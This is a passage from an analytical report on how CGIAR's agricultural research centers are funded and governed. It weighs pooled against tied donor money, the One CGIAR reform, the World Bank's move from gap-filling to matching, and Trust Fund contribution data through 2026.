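Their target therefore leaves room for pooled money. They object mainly to the organization built around the pool, whose governance they call "top-heavy, expensive, complicated, and resistant to program prioritization". They would cut the central office, now in southern France, to a small coordinating team with its staff spread across the centers. The CGIAR's chief executive, Ismahane Elouafi, also wants less administration. In the Crawford Fund's *Strengthening international agricultural research for a more food secure world* (2026), Coffey quotes her as telling the council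 that month that the CGIAR must become "smaller in bureaucracy".

Fowler and Coffey say that only about a third of the CGIAR's money now goes to the network as a whole or to established initiatives within it. This figure doesn't show how far donors are from the 75 percent target. It leaves out untied grants to single centers, which would count toward the target, and includes gifts to a chosen program, which are not general support.

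The small team would still have to divide whatever money donors gave to the system. If every donor met the target by giving to the system, the team would allocate about $750 million of a yearly budget of roughly $1 billion, more than twice what now goes to the network and its initiatives. If donors gave everything to the centers instead, the team would have almost nothing to allocate. Fowler and Coffey accept either outcome, but a team that divides $750 million a year would find it hard to stay small or out of politics.

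### Why the centers compete

The centers have long competed for money, staff and attention, and have duplicated each other's work. Fowler and Coffey think years of reorganization did little to change this because the cause is "cultural, not structural". According to CGIAR's *NCSC Advisory Note*, the CGIAR rebuilt its central board four times in 14 years, and it installed another new board in June 2026.

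Culture is probably the weaker part of Fowler and Coffey's explanation. They say that no reorganization will produce collaboration while "the underlying incentives reward competition", and those incentives come largely from how donors pay. As long as each center has to raise its own money, even cooperative managers have reason to compete. Some of their proposed remedies concern culture, such as lending staff to other centers and asking colleagues there to review candidates for promotion. Others concern money, including grants for joint teams and a larger share of flexible funding.

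Untied money would give a center less reason to chase every project. But the centers would compete for untied money too, since each would have to convince the ministry that it deserved general support more than the other centers did. To prevent that, donors would have to fix the centers' shares in advance or let somebody else divide the money.

### Who would control the pool

In July 2020, while the centers were voting on One CGIAR, IPES-Food, a group of food researchers and activists, sent the CGIAR an open letter. The full text appears in Third World Network's *The case for a real restructuring of global ag-research centres* (2020). IPES-Food's main charge was that a handful of funders already controlled "the purse strings" and that a single board would increase their control. It named the Gates Foundation, the World Bank and the US and British governments as the reform's main backers.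 Only 7 of the 22 members of the group managing the reform came from the global South.

IPES-Food also called the process "coercive". Centers heard that the CGIAR's budget would grow from $850 million to around $2 billion if the reform went through, and those that resisted were allegedly threatened with cuts. The letter gives no source for this allegation.

The planned change to the centers' boards is better documented. Under the plan in CGIAR (2020), the same eight to ten people would hold two thirds of the votes on every center's board. Each center would remain legally independent, but its other board members could never outvote this common group. The forestry centers CIFOR and ICRAF and the dryland crops center ICRISAT did not give the common group that majority or sign the integration agreement, according to CGIAR's *Approach with respect to non IFA Centers* (2023). ICRISAT later signed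 the agreement, in October 2023.

In April 2022, 75 agricultural experts, including former heads of CIMMYT, ICARDA and ICRISAT, wrote a letter protesting the One CGIAR reform. They credited the centers' early successes to their autonomy and to untied money, and complained that the reform had created a bureaucracy with unclear lines of authority. The next day Marco Ferroni, who chaired the CGIAR's System Board, replied that One CGIAR was not a merger and that the centers themselves had endorsed common governance in December 2019. He also cited a 2021 survey of nearly 4,000 staff, in which 71 percent expected the reform to increase the impact of their work and 5 percent did not. The exchange that followed the letter is in an annex to the report of the CGIAR's High-Level Advisory Panel, HLAP (2023).

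Ferroni was right that the centers remained separate legal bodies, but this doesn't answer the objection to giving outsiders a majority on their boards. The survey measured what staff expected before the new research programs started.

The votes on the System Council support only part of the critics' case. An opinion piece, Africa Is Country's *The external domination of Africa’s agricultural future* (2022), counted 20 votes, 5 held by countries of the global South and 15 by funders (governments, banks and the Gates Foundation). Funders could outvote the countries the research is meant to help. But the Gates Foundation had only one vote, so a few large funders could not control the council by voting, and their power comes instead from being able to take their money elsewhere.

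A separate center is at least as exposed to the power of large funders. IPES-Food's own example was IITA in Nigeria, which got as much as 65 percent of its money from the US government, the Gates Foundation and the African Development Bank. If one of those three left, IITA would have few other donors to make up the loss. Sending money to centers protects them from large funders only if each center has many donors or its donors commit for a long time.

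The critics also wanted different things from the centers. IPES-Food wanted farmers to help lead research on ecological farming, and it objected to some centers' focus on raising the yields of particular crops. Fowler and Coffey wanted all the centers to concentrate on sustainable productivity growth. The 75 experts valued untied money partly because it let centers meet "location specific research needs", but the World Bank's evaluators wanted it so that the centers would do less local work and more research that helps many countries. Untied money could pay for any of these programs, depending on who ran the center.

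Akinwumi Adesina, then president of the African Development Bank, made a historical argument for strong centers in a May 2022 speech. He said that from the 1980s the CGIAR tried to run rice research for Africa through a central program, and that there was a proposal to scrap the West African rice center and give its work to IRRI in the Philippines. The central program's varieties did not suit African conditions. The West African center, now AfricaRice, went on to develop the successful NERICA varieties.

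Adesina worked on NERICA, so he was not a neutral witness, but the case does show how central planners can miss what a center in the region would notice. It supports untied money less strongly, because in the same speech Adesina demanded that the CGIAR accept targets and payment by results, and build its work in Africa around a program that the African Development Bank had launched.

### Whether freer money produces better science

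Fowler and Coffey write that "consistent evidence across scientific disciplines" favors long-term, flexible funding, but they cite no studies for this. In one careful test, *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared American biomedical scientists working under two kinds of funding.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private nonprofit, chooses scientists and lets them change direction. It appoints them for about five years at a time, and the first review is lenient. The US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly fund specific projects for three to five years. Applicants must describe their experiments in advance, and reviewers often want to see early results before they approve a grant.

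Howard Hughes picks people who are already doing well, so Azoulay and colleagues compared its investigators with other successful scientists. They started with 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 and 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields but depended on outside grants, especially from the NIH. They dropped people in either group who had no close counterpart in the other, which left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. They then gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier papers, funding and other characteristics resembled those of the Howard Hughes investigators, and compared how each group's output changed.

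Howard Hughes funding raised the number of papers by 39 percent, the number among the most-cited 5 percent by 55 percent, and the number among the top 1 percent by 97 percent. The investigators also failed more often, publishing 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment, and they moved further from their old topics. Their output began to diverge from the comparison group's only four or five years after the appointments, when a three-year project would already have ended.

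The increase in failures suggests that the investigators were taking more risks. If Howard Hughes had simply picked better scientists, one would expect more hits but not more failures. But Azoulay and colleagues could not rule out that the judges were good at spotting people who were about to try something new.

A bigger problem is that Howard Hughes investigators had generous budgets as well as more freedom. Per dollar, they published no more papers than NIH-funded scientists did. They also received better feedback on their work, so the study does not separate the effect of flexibility from the effects of money and feedback.

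The result may not apply to a breeding center. The study followed exceptional scientists who ran their own laboratories, while an untied grant to IRRI gives freedom to IRRI's managers. The managers might pass that freedom on or give the breeders a detailed three-year plan. Fowler and Coffey's claim is plausible for exploratory research but less so for genebanks, where steady upkeep matters more than taking risks.

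The study also provides no evidence for or against pooling, because it compares two central funders with different rules. Howard Hughes and the NIH each divide a large budget among many laboratories. Howard Hughes gave its scientists great freedom, but it decided centrally who kept that freedom, and it was quite selective. It dropped 15.5 percent of its investigators at the end of their first term and 28 percent of the rest at the end of the second, so about four in ten had gone after two terms.

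### Who would choose between the centers

The main objection to giving untied money to separate centers is that nobody is responsible for choosing between them. Each center can set its own priorities, but it cannot decide that another center needs the money more. Sweden's 2010 gift to 15 centers did not avoid this problem, because the Swedish aid agency had to decide how much each one got. When every donor decides separately, the total for each center depends on many decisions that nobody has added up.

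Suppose the centers receive $200 million in untied grants, and then a new wheat disease appears. Another $5 million for wheat would produce $4 of benefits per dollar, while the least useful $5 million at another center produces $1 per dollar. Moving the money would add $15 million in benefits, but the other center's director has no reason to give it up.

A central body could move the money. If that body costs 2 percent of the grants, or $4 million, the centers lose $8 million in benefits and the net gain is $7 million. If it costs 5 percent, the centers lose $20 million and would do better without it. The central body could also wrongly take $5 million away from wheat, which would lose about $15 million in benefits. At a cost of 2 percent, it would have to be right at least 77 percent of the time to be worth having.

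The case for sending money to the centers is therefore strongest when the central body is expensive or has poor judgment, and when the centers' needs change slowly. It is weakest when a center has to be made smaller. Fowler and Coffey want a merger review of every center with a budget under $50 million, but a small center with loyal donors and untied money could ignore the result. They also complain that many centers have strayed from their core work, and untied grants would let this continue.

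The centers could try to settle these questions among themselves. In CGIAR's *Communiqué from the General Assembly of Centers* (2025), they asked for their board chairs to hold a majority on the central board, partly to cut costs. The chairs have had that majority since June 2026. They know the centers well and have good reason to keep the central office small, but each has a duty to one center, so they are unlikely to cut one another's budgets.

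The World Bank's old practice of gap-filling partly solved the problem without a pool. In the wheat example, a donor like the Bank could give the wheat center an extra $5 million without taking anything from the other centers. This requires one donor with enough untied money to fill the gaps and the discipline to follow the scientists' advice. Gap-filling also only adds money, so a center that already has too much would keep the excess.

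## Whether tied money changed what the centers researched

The World Bank stopped gap-filling in the 1990s, while other donors were tying more of their gifts. The Bank's evaluators thought the two changes together had pulled the centers away from the research they did best.

Between 1992 and 2001, the tied share of donors' money rose from 36 to 57 percent, mostly after 1998. Over the same years, the centers cut their spending on productivity research by 6.5 percent a year after inflation. Productivity research covers breeding and better ways of growing crops and raising animals, fish and trees. The centers' combined spending on policy research and environmental protection grew by 3.1 percent a year.

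The total budget also shrank, by 1.8 percent a year after inflation. In 2000 prices, untied money fell from $241 million to $141 million and tied money rose from $139 million to $195 million, according to the annexes to the World Bank evaluation. The increase in tied money replaced just over half of the untied money the centers lost.

The figure of 6.5 percent is probably too high. Until 1998 some of the centers' projects were outside the members' agreed research agenda, and the evaluators' spending figures for the early years omit those projects. To make the years comparable, the evaluators in effect assumed that the centers had divided the missing money like the rest. But according to their annexes, productivity research made up only 30 percent of the work outside the agenda in 1994, compared with 47 percent of the work on it. Productivity's share therefore fell as the outside projects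 joined the agenda, even if no scientist did anything differently. Counting all projects in every year gives a decline of between 4 and 5.5 percent a year, depending on how one fits the trend. This is still a large loss, about a third of the spending over nine years.

The evidence is weaker for the evaluators' charge that the centers had turned to local services, which national institutes should have provided. The evaluators sorted the centers' 284 projects in 2000 by who could use the results. They judged that 172 produced global public goods, 106 produced national public goods that also benefited neighboring countries, and only 6 served a single country. They may have undercounted local work, because they relied on descriptions of one to three pages and a broad project could contain several narrow donor contracts. Nobody did the same count for 1992, so there is no evidence that local work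 had increased.

### Filling gaps and matching gifts

The evaluators blamed two rule changes. The first was the World Bank's switch from gap-filling to matching, which happened in stages, according to Anderson and Dalrymple. From 1994 to 1996, the Bank still used about half of its grant to fill gaps. It planned to distribute 60 percent of the grant by matching in 1997 and 73 percent in 1998. By 2001, it was adding about 12 cents to every dollar a center raised elsewhere.

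Suppose scientific advisers want to divide $100 million among three programs. Other donors have given $80 million in tied gifts, and the Bank has $20 million of untied money to add. The table shows the result in millions of dollars.

| Program | Advisers' target | Other donors' gifts | Total with gap-filling | Total with matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breeding | 50 | 25 | 45 | 31.25 |
| Policy | 30 | 30 | 30 | 37.5 |
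| Environment | 20 | 25 | 25 | 31.25 |

With gap-filling, the Bank puts all its money into breeding, the only program below its target. Breeding still ends up $5 million short, because other donors gave environmental research $5 million more than the advisers wanted and the Bank cannot take it back. With matching, the Bank adds 25 cents to each dollar from other donors, and breeding ends up $18.75 million short. A bigger matching grant would not correct this, because it would make every program larger but leave each with the same share of the total.

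The example follows a general rule. Let U be the untied money, and let E be the total amount by which tied gifts exceed the targets of the programs they went to. If the targets add up to the whole budget, then

total of the gaps = U + E.

In the example, one program is 25 short of its target, the untied money (U) is 20, and the amount by which tied gifts exceed targets (E) is 5. Using untied money to fill gaps can cover U of the shortfall but always leaves E uncovered. Untied money can therefore restore the advisers' priorities only if no program's tied gifts exceed its target.

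The share of money that donors tie is thus a poor measure of the harm they do. If the other donors had given $40 million, $24 million and $16 million to the three programs, 80 percent of the budget would have been tied and the Bank could still have met every target. But if donors had tied only $25 million, all of it to environmental research, that program would have been $5 million over its target even with the other $75 million untied. A rise in the tied share from 36 to 57 percent does not in itself show that donors distorted the research, but it makes it more likely that some program goes over its target, and it leaves less untied money to correct the others.

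When gifts leave programs below their targets, gap-filling cancels the effect of a donor's choice. Suppose gifts are again $40 million, $24 million and $16 million, and a donor moves $4 million from breeding to the environment. The Bank then moves $4 million of its own money from the environment to breeding, and every program gets what it would have received anyway. The donor can still tell its parliament that it paid for environmental research. But to get more environmental research done, it has to give enough to push the program past its target, and gap-filling may encourage the most determined donors to do so.

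The Bank's actual gap-filling was less effective than in this example. The Bank filled gaps in the budgets of centers rather than programs, and for most of the period it aimed to provide no more than 25 percent of any center's money. Under that limit, it could have added only $8.3 million to breeding in the example, for a total of $33.3 million, barely more than under matching. Anderson and Dalrymple also thought that gap-filling had discouraged some centers from looking for other donors.

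The US aid agency had also helped the Bank fill gaps by taking shortfalls into account when it divided its own gifts. Together they provided 35 to 40 percent of the CGIAR's money. The United States then cut its contribution from $66 million in 1992 to $42 million in 1994, so much of the money for filling gaps would have disappeared even if the Bank had kept its old rule.

Matching redirected the Bank's money. Between 1994 and 2000, the Bank's share of funding for the agreed agenda fell from 24 to 13 percent at IITA and from 23 to 12 percent at CIMMYT, both of which breed major food crops. At ICRAF, the agroforestry center, it rose from 6.5 to 14 percent. These figures, from the World Bank annexes, fit the evaluators' account, but the Bank's share rose even more at the center for plant genetic resources, from 4 to 16.5 percent. Matching rewarded centers that were good at raising money, including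 some whose work the evaluators wanted more of.

### The wider research agenda

The other rule change made more projects eligible for the Bank's matching funds. Before 1995 the centers divided their work into "core" projects, which had the highest priority, and "complementary" ones, which donors paid for separately. In 1995 the CGIAR expanded its agreed research agenda to include complementary projects within its mandate.

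The change grew out of the funding crisis. The Bank had offered an extra $20 million if other donors put up two dollars for every dollar of its own. Donors could meet this condition by moving existing money out of complementary projects or by relabeling the projects. Of the $49 million that the CGIAR raised to stabilize its finances in 1994, $28 million was redirected or relabeled in this way. By 1998 the centers no longer reported any projects outside the agenda, so almost everything they did could attract the Bank's match.

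Under gap-filling, some centers had relabeled projects in the opposite direction. Anderson and Dalrymple recount that in the 1980s these centers moved projects out of the core because this made their core funding look smaller and entitled them to more money from the Bank.

The Technical Advisory Committee still formally controlled the agenda, but it passed most projects. A project was supposed to produce an international public good, have high priority and a reasonable chance of success, and be something no other supplier could do as well for the cost. When the committee rejected three projects at one center, a finance committee made up of donors approved them for matching funds anyway. Every year the advisory committee's scientists compared the centers' plans with the agreed priorities and pointed out the differences, but they no longer had a donor who would use its money to close the gaps.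 In the evaluators' survey, 67 percent of respondents said the committee's role in setting priorities had declined over the decade.

The committee had clearly lost power, but how much this changed the research is less certain. The World Bank evaluators conceded that it was difficult to document whether the centers followed the committee's priorities less closely than before. Their tables suggest that the difference was modest for breeding. Counting all projects, breeding's share of spending fell from about 22 percent in 1992 to 18 percent in 2001, but the official target also fell, from the 22 percent that the committee recommended in 1992 to the 20 percent that the members later approved. About half of the decline therefore followed the CGIAR's stated priorities.

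The remaining gap was about $7 million in 2001. The Bank could have closed it with less than a fifth of the $38 million it was distributing by matching. The centers strayed further from the agreed priorities on individual commodities. In their plans for 2001, 8 of 19 commodities were in line with those priorities, but in the plans for 2002 only 2 were.

### How tied projects use up untied money

Tied grants can also weaken a center's own program without changing anyone's priorities. Every project uses offices, accountants, computers and managers, and donors often pay less than the full cost of these.

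Suppose a center runs $10 million of tied projects. Its overhead on them is 18 percent, or $1.8 million, but the donors pay only 10 percent, or $1 million. The center has to cover the other $0.8 million from its untied money. If it started with $4 million of untied money, it has $3.2 million left for its own priorities. If it then wins another $10 million of projects on the same terms, the center grows, but its managers have only $2.4 million left to direct.

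In the example with the three programs, if the donors underpaid overhead on their $80 million of projects by the same 8 percentage points, $6.4 million of the Bank's $20 million would go to overhead. That would leave $13.6 million for filling gaps, and breeding would get $38.6 million instead of $45 million.

The centers' accounts for 2000 suggest that untied money paid most of the management costs of tied projects. Management cost $61 million, or 18 percent of all spending. Untied money paid $54 million of that and tied money less than $7 million, although tied money paid for 64 percent of the research. If tied projects had paid for management in proportion to their share of the research, they would have paid $39 million. By that measure, untied money covered about $32 million of their management costs, a fifth of all the untied money the centers spent that year.

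That estimate is too high if some centers recorded overhead payments from tied grants as untied income. It also counts all overhead as growing with the number of projects, but a center needs a director and a board however many projects it has. Even so, half the estimate would be more than twice the $7 million shortfall in breeding funds in 2001.

Small projects probably made the problem worse. In 2000 the centers spent an average of about $115,000 on each of 1,592 projects named by donors. They spent less than $10,000 on one project in five, and more than $500,000 on only 55. A $10,000 project that pays 10 percent overhead brings in $1,000 toward the cost of negotiating, accounting for and reporting on it.

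The 2007 donor list of World Agroforestry, the name ICRAF was using by then, has more than 100 entries, and only 17 include any untied money. Tied gifts made up 70 percent of the total. The European Union tied everything it gave, and the United States tied 80 percent. Germany appears twice, once for an untied gift and once for a tied one from its technical aid agency. Britain tied only 31 percent of its gift, although it had tied 95 percent of its money for the CGIAR as a whole in 2001. Either Britain had changed its policy or it trusted this center more than most. Either way, it had tied its earlier money by choice, not because its parliament required it.

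World Agroforestry could rely on tied grants more easily than most centers because it spent the smallest share on management, 9 percent of its spending in 2000. An overhead payment of 10 percent would have covered nearly all of that. At the West African rice center, where management took 31 percent, the same payment would have left most of the management costs uncovered.

### What else could have changed the research

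The World Bank evaluators did not think that tied money was the only cause. They also listed several others:

- Breeding had become unpopular in some donor countries because of the Green Revolution's reputation.
- More intensive farming had damaged soils and water, and the evaluators thought the CGIAR was right to respond.
- Environmental campaigns had grown stronger, especially around the 1992 UN conference in Rio de Janeiro.
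- Many governments had neglected their own research institutes, so donors asked the centers to do work closer to the farmer.
- The CGIAR's leaders had not explored the full implications of biotechnology, because they wanted to avoid controversy among the centers and among members who decided by consensus.

The global report of IAASTD, an international assessment of agricultural science and technology, puts more weight on the CGIAR's collective decisions. It attributes the expansion of the early 1990s to a wish for more research on natural resources and a wider range of partners. Some people resisted because they feared that new centers would take money from the old ones. To some extent this happened, as the share of funding that went to the four centers for forests, fish, water and agroforestry rose from 12 to 17 percent between 1994 and 2001. The members had admitted these centers by 1992,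 when the tied share was still 36 percent. One former chairman told the World Bank evaluators that donors tended to "pile on" new tasks because the CGIAR had been so successful.

Some of these causes are compatible with the evaluators' explanation. If voters dislike breeding, a ministry may tie its money to environmental work, and the voters' opinion then affects the center's research through the tied money. A ban on tying might not have changed the outcome, since the ministry could have voted for a greener agenda or withheld its money. Damaged soils are a competing explanation, because scientists with untied money might have chosen to study them anyway.

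The timing is evidence against tied money being the main cause. The table, based on the World Bank annexes, includes projects both on and off the agreed agenda. The 1995 figure for productivity research is based on the assumption that the off-agenda projects had the same mix as in 1994.

| Year | Tied share of funding (%) | Productivity research as share of spending (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 36 | 46 |
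| 1995 | 37 | 44 |
| 1998 | 39 | 37 |
| 2001 | 57 | 35 |

Productivity research lost 7 points between 1995 and 1998, while the tied share barely rose. The tied share then jumped by 18 points, and productivity research lost only 2 more. Since most of the decline came before the jump, the growth in tied money probably didn't cause most of it.

Some of the earlier drop may only reflect the CGIAR's reform of how it budgeted and classified its projects. About 5 of the 7 points came in 1996, just after that reform. Reported spending on policy research also jumped 54 percent that year, and research centers seldom change direction that fast.

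The switch to matching fits the timing better, but it involved too little money to explain the whole fall in productivity research's share of spending. If the Bank had kept gap-filling and put every dollar it used for matching in 2001 into productivity research, that share would have been about 42 percent instead of 35, still 4 points below its 1992 level. The true effect of the switch must have been smaller, since gap-filling had never put all the Bank's money into productivity research.

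In 2000, almost exactly the same share of tied and untied money went to breeding across the CGIAR. The share going to sustainable farming methods was 3 percentage points higher for tied money, and the share going to policy was 2 points higher. The differences were larger at individual centers. At IRRI, the share going to breeding was 5 points lower for tied money than for untied money, while at the West African rice center it was 11 points higher.

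A center can shift its untied money in response to tied gifts. If a donor pays for a breeder, the center can spend the untied money it saves on something else. If a donor starts a policy project and pays only part of the cost, the center may have to add untied money. Either response can make the two budgets look alike whether or not tied gifts changed the total, so the similarity doesn't show that tied gifts had no effect.

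To separate the causes, the evaluators would have needed to compare centers whose donors had started tying more of their money for reasons unrelated to the research, such as a new accounting law at home, with centers whose donors had not. They had only ten years of totals, and donors' preferences, the rules and the accounting categories all changed during that time. At most, their figures support the conclusion that tied money helped donors steer the centers in a direction that many donors and some of the scientists already favored.

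The evidence that tied projects used up untied money is stronger, because it comes from the centers' accounts for a single year and does not depend on explaining a trend.

### Africa, short projects and seeds

In later years, the centers' work kept moving toward the regions donors preferred. Sub-Saharan Africa received 41 percent of the CGIAR's spending in 1997 and 53 percent in 2015, according to Beintema and Echeverría. Over the same period, the share for Central and West Asia and North Africa fell from 12 to 5 percent, and the share for Asia and the Pacific fell from 30 to 26 percent. Total spending more than doubled in real terms between 2006 and 2014, so Asia and the Pacific almost certainly got more money in 2015 than in 1997 despite its smaller share.

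Whether this was a distortion depends on what the money was meant to achieve. At the time of the 2003 evaluation, 43 percent of the world's poor lived in South Asia and 24 percent in sub-Saharan Africa, which was already getting 44 percent of the CGIAR's spending. If the CGIAR had allocated money by the number of poor people, it would have spent less in Africa. But African countries also had weaker research institutes and had gained less from the early rice and wheat varieties, so another dollar may have done more there. Scientists free to allocate the money could have reached the same split as the donors, so we can't tell from the regional totals who chose it.

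The shift to projects of less than three years, which Beintema and Echeverría also reported, is harder to defend on scientific grounds. A donor may have good reasons to prefer Africa to Asia, but a shorter grant doesn't reduce the time it takes to breed plants and animals. Short projects also discourage centers from buying equipment that takes many years to pay for itself. The World Bank evaluators gave biotechnology as an example. The CGIAR was spending about $25 million on it, spread over several centers, and experts told the evaluators that this was too little and that project-by-project funding was holding back investment in equipment.

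The seed collections had a similar problem. The centers held about 600,000 samples at the time, and the evaluators found that an unknown number had deteriorated for lack of money. Yet the centers' reported spending on biodiversity rose from about $20 million in 1992 to $34 million in 2001. Donors were evidently willing to pay for biodiversity projects, but few would pay to run the genebanks, which relied on the shrinking supply of untied money. The genebanks remained unusually dependent on shared money after the Trust Fund opened. Beintema and Echeverría found that between 2012 and 2019 the genebank program was one of only three CGIAR programs that did not get most of their money from gifts to single centers and bilateral projects.

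## Whether donors untied their money when a common fund was built

When the Trust Fund opened in 2010, the CGIAR's donors could pool their money for the first time. The members who set it up wanted more money for research, steadier funding so that centers could plan five to ten years ahead, and a larger untied share. Jonathan Wadsworth, the executive secretary of the Fund Council, reviewed the fund's first five years in CGIAR (2016). By the end of that period, donors were giving much more, but most of the increase was tied.

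### The fund's first five years

After the fund opened, the CGIAR's yearly spending grew by 68 percent, reaching $1.1 billion in 2014, compared with 51 percent growth in the five years before. Wadsworth thought the fund had probably helped, but acknowledged having no evidence of what donors would have given without it. Food prices may have mattered as much. They spiked in 2008, and world leaders meeting in Italy the next year promised more money for food security, according to The Hagstrom Report's *World Bank continues CGIAR funding only after U.S. push to maintain it* (2015). By 2015 prices had fallen, and the CGIAR's income was falling too.

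Donors paid these amounts into the fund, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Window 1 (whole portfolio) | Window 2 (one program) | Window 3 (one center) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 260 | 56 | 69 |
| 2012 | 185 | 132 | 197 |
| 2013 | 217 | 136 | 299 |
| 2014 | 189 | 111 | 255 |
| 2015 (estimate) | 109 | 121 | 280 |

Window 1 fell from two thirds of the fund to about a fifth. The first row exaggerates the decline because two of the World Bank's yearly $50 million payments happened to arrive in 2011. Without the extra payment, Window 1 held roughly steady until 2014 and then fell by more than 40 percent in a single year.

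Window 3 grew fastest. The fund's designers had meant it to be temporary, but donors came to use it for contracted projects and objected strongly whenever anyone suggested closing it. Wadsworth suspected that it had attracted money that would otherwise have gone into the pool. The donors' own figures only partly support this. The United States and the Gates Foundation accounted for about 85 percent of Window 3's growth, and neither had ever put much into Window 1. The United States moved about a third of its Window 2 money into Window 3 in 2015, but that was only around $11 million. Contributing through Window 3 made both donors eligible for a seat on the Fund Council, which paying a center directly would not have done.

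The money did not become much steadier. According to CGIAR's 2017 paper on its funding channels, agreements lasting more than a year covered about 40 percent of the fund's receipts at their peak, but only 16 percent by 2016. Most payments arrived in the last three or four months of the year, so centers had to start work before they knew their budgets. Two donors who together gave 30 percent of the pooled money were usually the last to announce their decisions. Tied projects lasted about three years on average, so research managers who wanted predictable budgets had good reason to prefer them. From 2012 on, the Fund Council repeatedly discussed asking donors for pledges of three to five years, but never decided whether to.

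Donors did not untie more of their money when the common fund was built. Untied grants to centers made up about 34 percent of the CGIAR's funding in 2010, the year before donors started using the fund. The fund's Windows 1 and 2 together made up 35 percent at their peak in 2014, but more than a third of what donors paid into them that year was Window 2 money for programs the donors had picked. Between 2011 and 2014, the new research programs planned on $1.7 billion from the two windows but received $1.1 billion. Over the same years, they raised 3 percent more than planned from Window 3 and bilateral projects.

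Pooled money continued to fall after 2015, to $180 million in 2016. After inflation, that was worth slightly less than the $145 million of untied money the centers received in 2001. Beintema and Echeverría calculated that Windows 1 and 2 provided an average of 27 percent of funding between 2011 and 2019, compared with 23 percent for Window 3 and 47 percent for bilateral money. They also found pooled funding in 2019 was less than half its 2014 level after inflation.

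That last comparison probably overstates the fall in donors' payments. The centers spent $382 million of pooled money in 2014, but donors paid in only $300 million that year, and the fund covered much of the difference from earlier years' balances. In 2019 donors paid in $196 million, about a third less than in 2014 before adjusting for inflation, which is still a serious loss for a fund meant to increase these payments.

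### How much of the loss was tying

Pooled money can fall because donors give less in total or because they pool a smaller share of what they give. If P is pooled money, T is total funding and s is the pooled share, then

change in P = (old s × change in T) + (new T × change in s).

If total funding in 2014 is set at 100, pooled funding was 35. By 2019 total funding had fallen to 71 and the pooled share to 22 percent, so pooled funding was about 16. Of the 19 points lost, 10 came from the fall in total funding and 9 from the fall in the pooled share.

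The untied share of funding can fall even if no donor ties more of its money. Suppose one donor gives $60 million untied and another gives $40 million tied. If the first donor's budget is cut in half, the untied share drops from 60 to 43 percent.

Telling the two apart requires following the same donors over time. CGIAR did this for the ten largest pooled donors, who supplied more than 90 percent of pooled money in 2012. By 2015 they were giving $71 million less through Window 1 and $10 million more through Window 2, so their pooled money had fallen by about $61 million. They were also giving $49 million more through Window 3 and $27 million less in bilateral projects, so their tied money outside the pool had risen by $22 million. Roughly a third of the lost pooled money therefore moved into tied channels, and the rest left CGIAR. Exchange rates probably account for part of what left, since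 a stronger dollar reduces the dollar value of a gift made in pounds or kronor.

Two donors account for two thirds of Window 1's collapse in 2015. Britain cut its Window 1 gift by $37 million and raised its Window 2 gifts by $31 million. It did this after an independent review of the programs' performance, so it was tying its money to reward quality, as donors who favor tying say they should be able to do.

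The other was the World Bank, which gave less. Early in 2015 its officials began telling the CGIAR's leaders that the Bank meant to end its grant within two years. The two leading members of the Senate's agriculture committee and 46 American groups, including farmers' organizations, universities and Oxfam, protested. The Bank then settled on a cut from $50 million to $30 million a year and promised to go no lower through 2018. It said it wanted the CGIAR to depend less on the Bank's budget, and proposed a new investment fund whose profits would pay for research. Peter McPherson, a former head of the US aid agency who was behind the protest, told The Hagstrom Report that the cut was "a signal to other donors".

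In 2003 the Bank's own evaluators urged it to persuade other donors to untie their money. In 2015 the Bank was cutting its contribution to Window 1, which was one of the two largest.

### Explanations from the time

CGIAR's 2017 paper compared the funding system to a "tragedy of the commons", the same trap as in the earlier example of the four donors. This explains why donors are always tempted to tie their money. But the temptation was just as strong in 2012, when Window 1 was holding up, so something else must explain the timing of its fall.

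The paper also listed more specific complaints, including the lack of choice within programs and the suspicion that pooled money subsidized other donors' projects. Some donors feared that approving a set of programs for six years would commit all the money and leave no way to respond to poor results or to new problems such as drug-resistant microbes. Others thought the programs were too broad for the money available. These complaints fit the timing better, because by 2015 donors had seen several years of results and were about to commit to a second round of programs. But the paper reported what donors said in conversation, and donors cutting their aid budgets have a reason to blame the recipient.

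Wadsworth pointed to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which severely restricts earmarking and gets much more of its money in long-term pledges. Many of its donors also fund the CGIAR. If those governments can give untied money to fight malaria, their laws probably don't prevent them from giving it for agricultural research. One likely reason for the difference is that a CGIAR donor who dislikes the pool's rules can give the same money directly to a center, which will welcome it. In 2015 the centers were running about 2,300 Window 3 and bilateral projects, 59 percent of them worth less than $500,000.

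### One CGIAR's promises and results

One CGIAR was supposed to bring in more money and pool more of it. According to the critics' open letter, centers heard in 2020 that their combined budget would reach around $2 billion. In its budget for 2025, CGIAR (2024) kept that target but set a later date, aiming to raise $4 billion in total from 2025 to 2027 and reach $2 billion a year by 2030.

The same budget shows how modest the CGIAR's ambition for pooling had become. To get on course for $4 billion, the CGIAR needed $370 million of pooled money in 2025 and expected another $780 million from Window 3 and bilateral projects. Even if everything had gone to plan, only 32 percent of that year's money would have been pooled.

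In 2023, the reform's best year, revenue reached $870 million, hardly more than the $850 million the centers had started with, although the 2023 figure leaves out three centers that the earlier one probably included. Of the 2023 revenue, 35 percent came through the pool, 24 percent through Window 3 and 37 percent from bilateral projects. The pooled share had risen from 22 percent in 2019, but only back to its 2014 level.

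But donors did respond to the reform. Their pooled contributions grew by 71 percent between 2020 and 2023, even though aid to the sectors the CGIAR works in fell by 15 percent in 2022. Germany made its first large untied contribution to Window 1, and Britain returned to its earlier level of giving. The European Commission, which had been unable to use trust funds run by the World Bank, found a way to put money into the pool, so donors can evidently change their rules against pooling when they want to.

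The table shows how much of the pooled money was untied, in millions of dollars. The first three rows show contributions, from CGIAR's financial report for 2023. The remaining rows show budgets for new money, from the revised 2024 budget (CGIAR, 2024) and the budgets that followed it, the latest of which is CGIAR (2025). In the budget rows, the small amount left over is the 2 percent charge for central costs.

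| Year | New pooled money | Untied | Tied to work the donor chose | Untied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, contributions | 189 | 81 | 108 | 43% |
| 2022, contributions | 281 | 120 | 161 | 43% |
| 2023, contributions | 323 | 138 | 185 | 43% |
| 2024, budget | 308 | 127 | 175 | 41% |
| 2025, budget | 301 | 133 | 162 | 44% |
| 2026, budget | 202 | 104 | 94 | 52% |

Between 2020 and 2023, donors increased their untied funding by $57 million and their funding for work they had chosen by $77 million. The reform enlarged the pool but did not raise the untied share. The 2023 total is slightly inflated because it includes $35 million that donors paid early for use in 2024.

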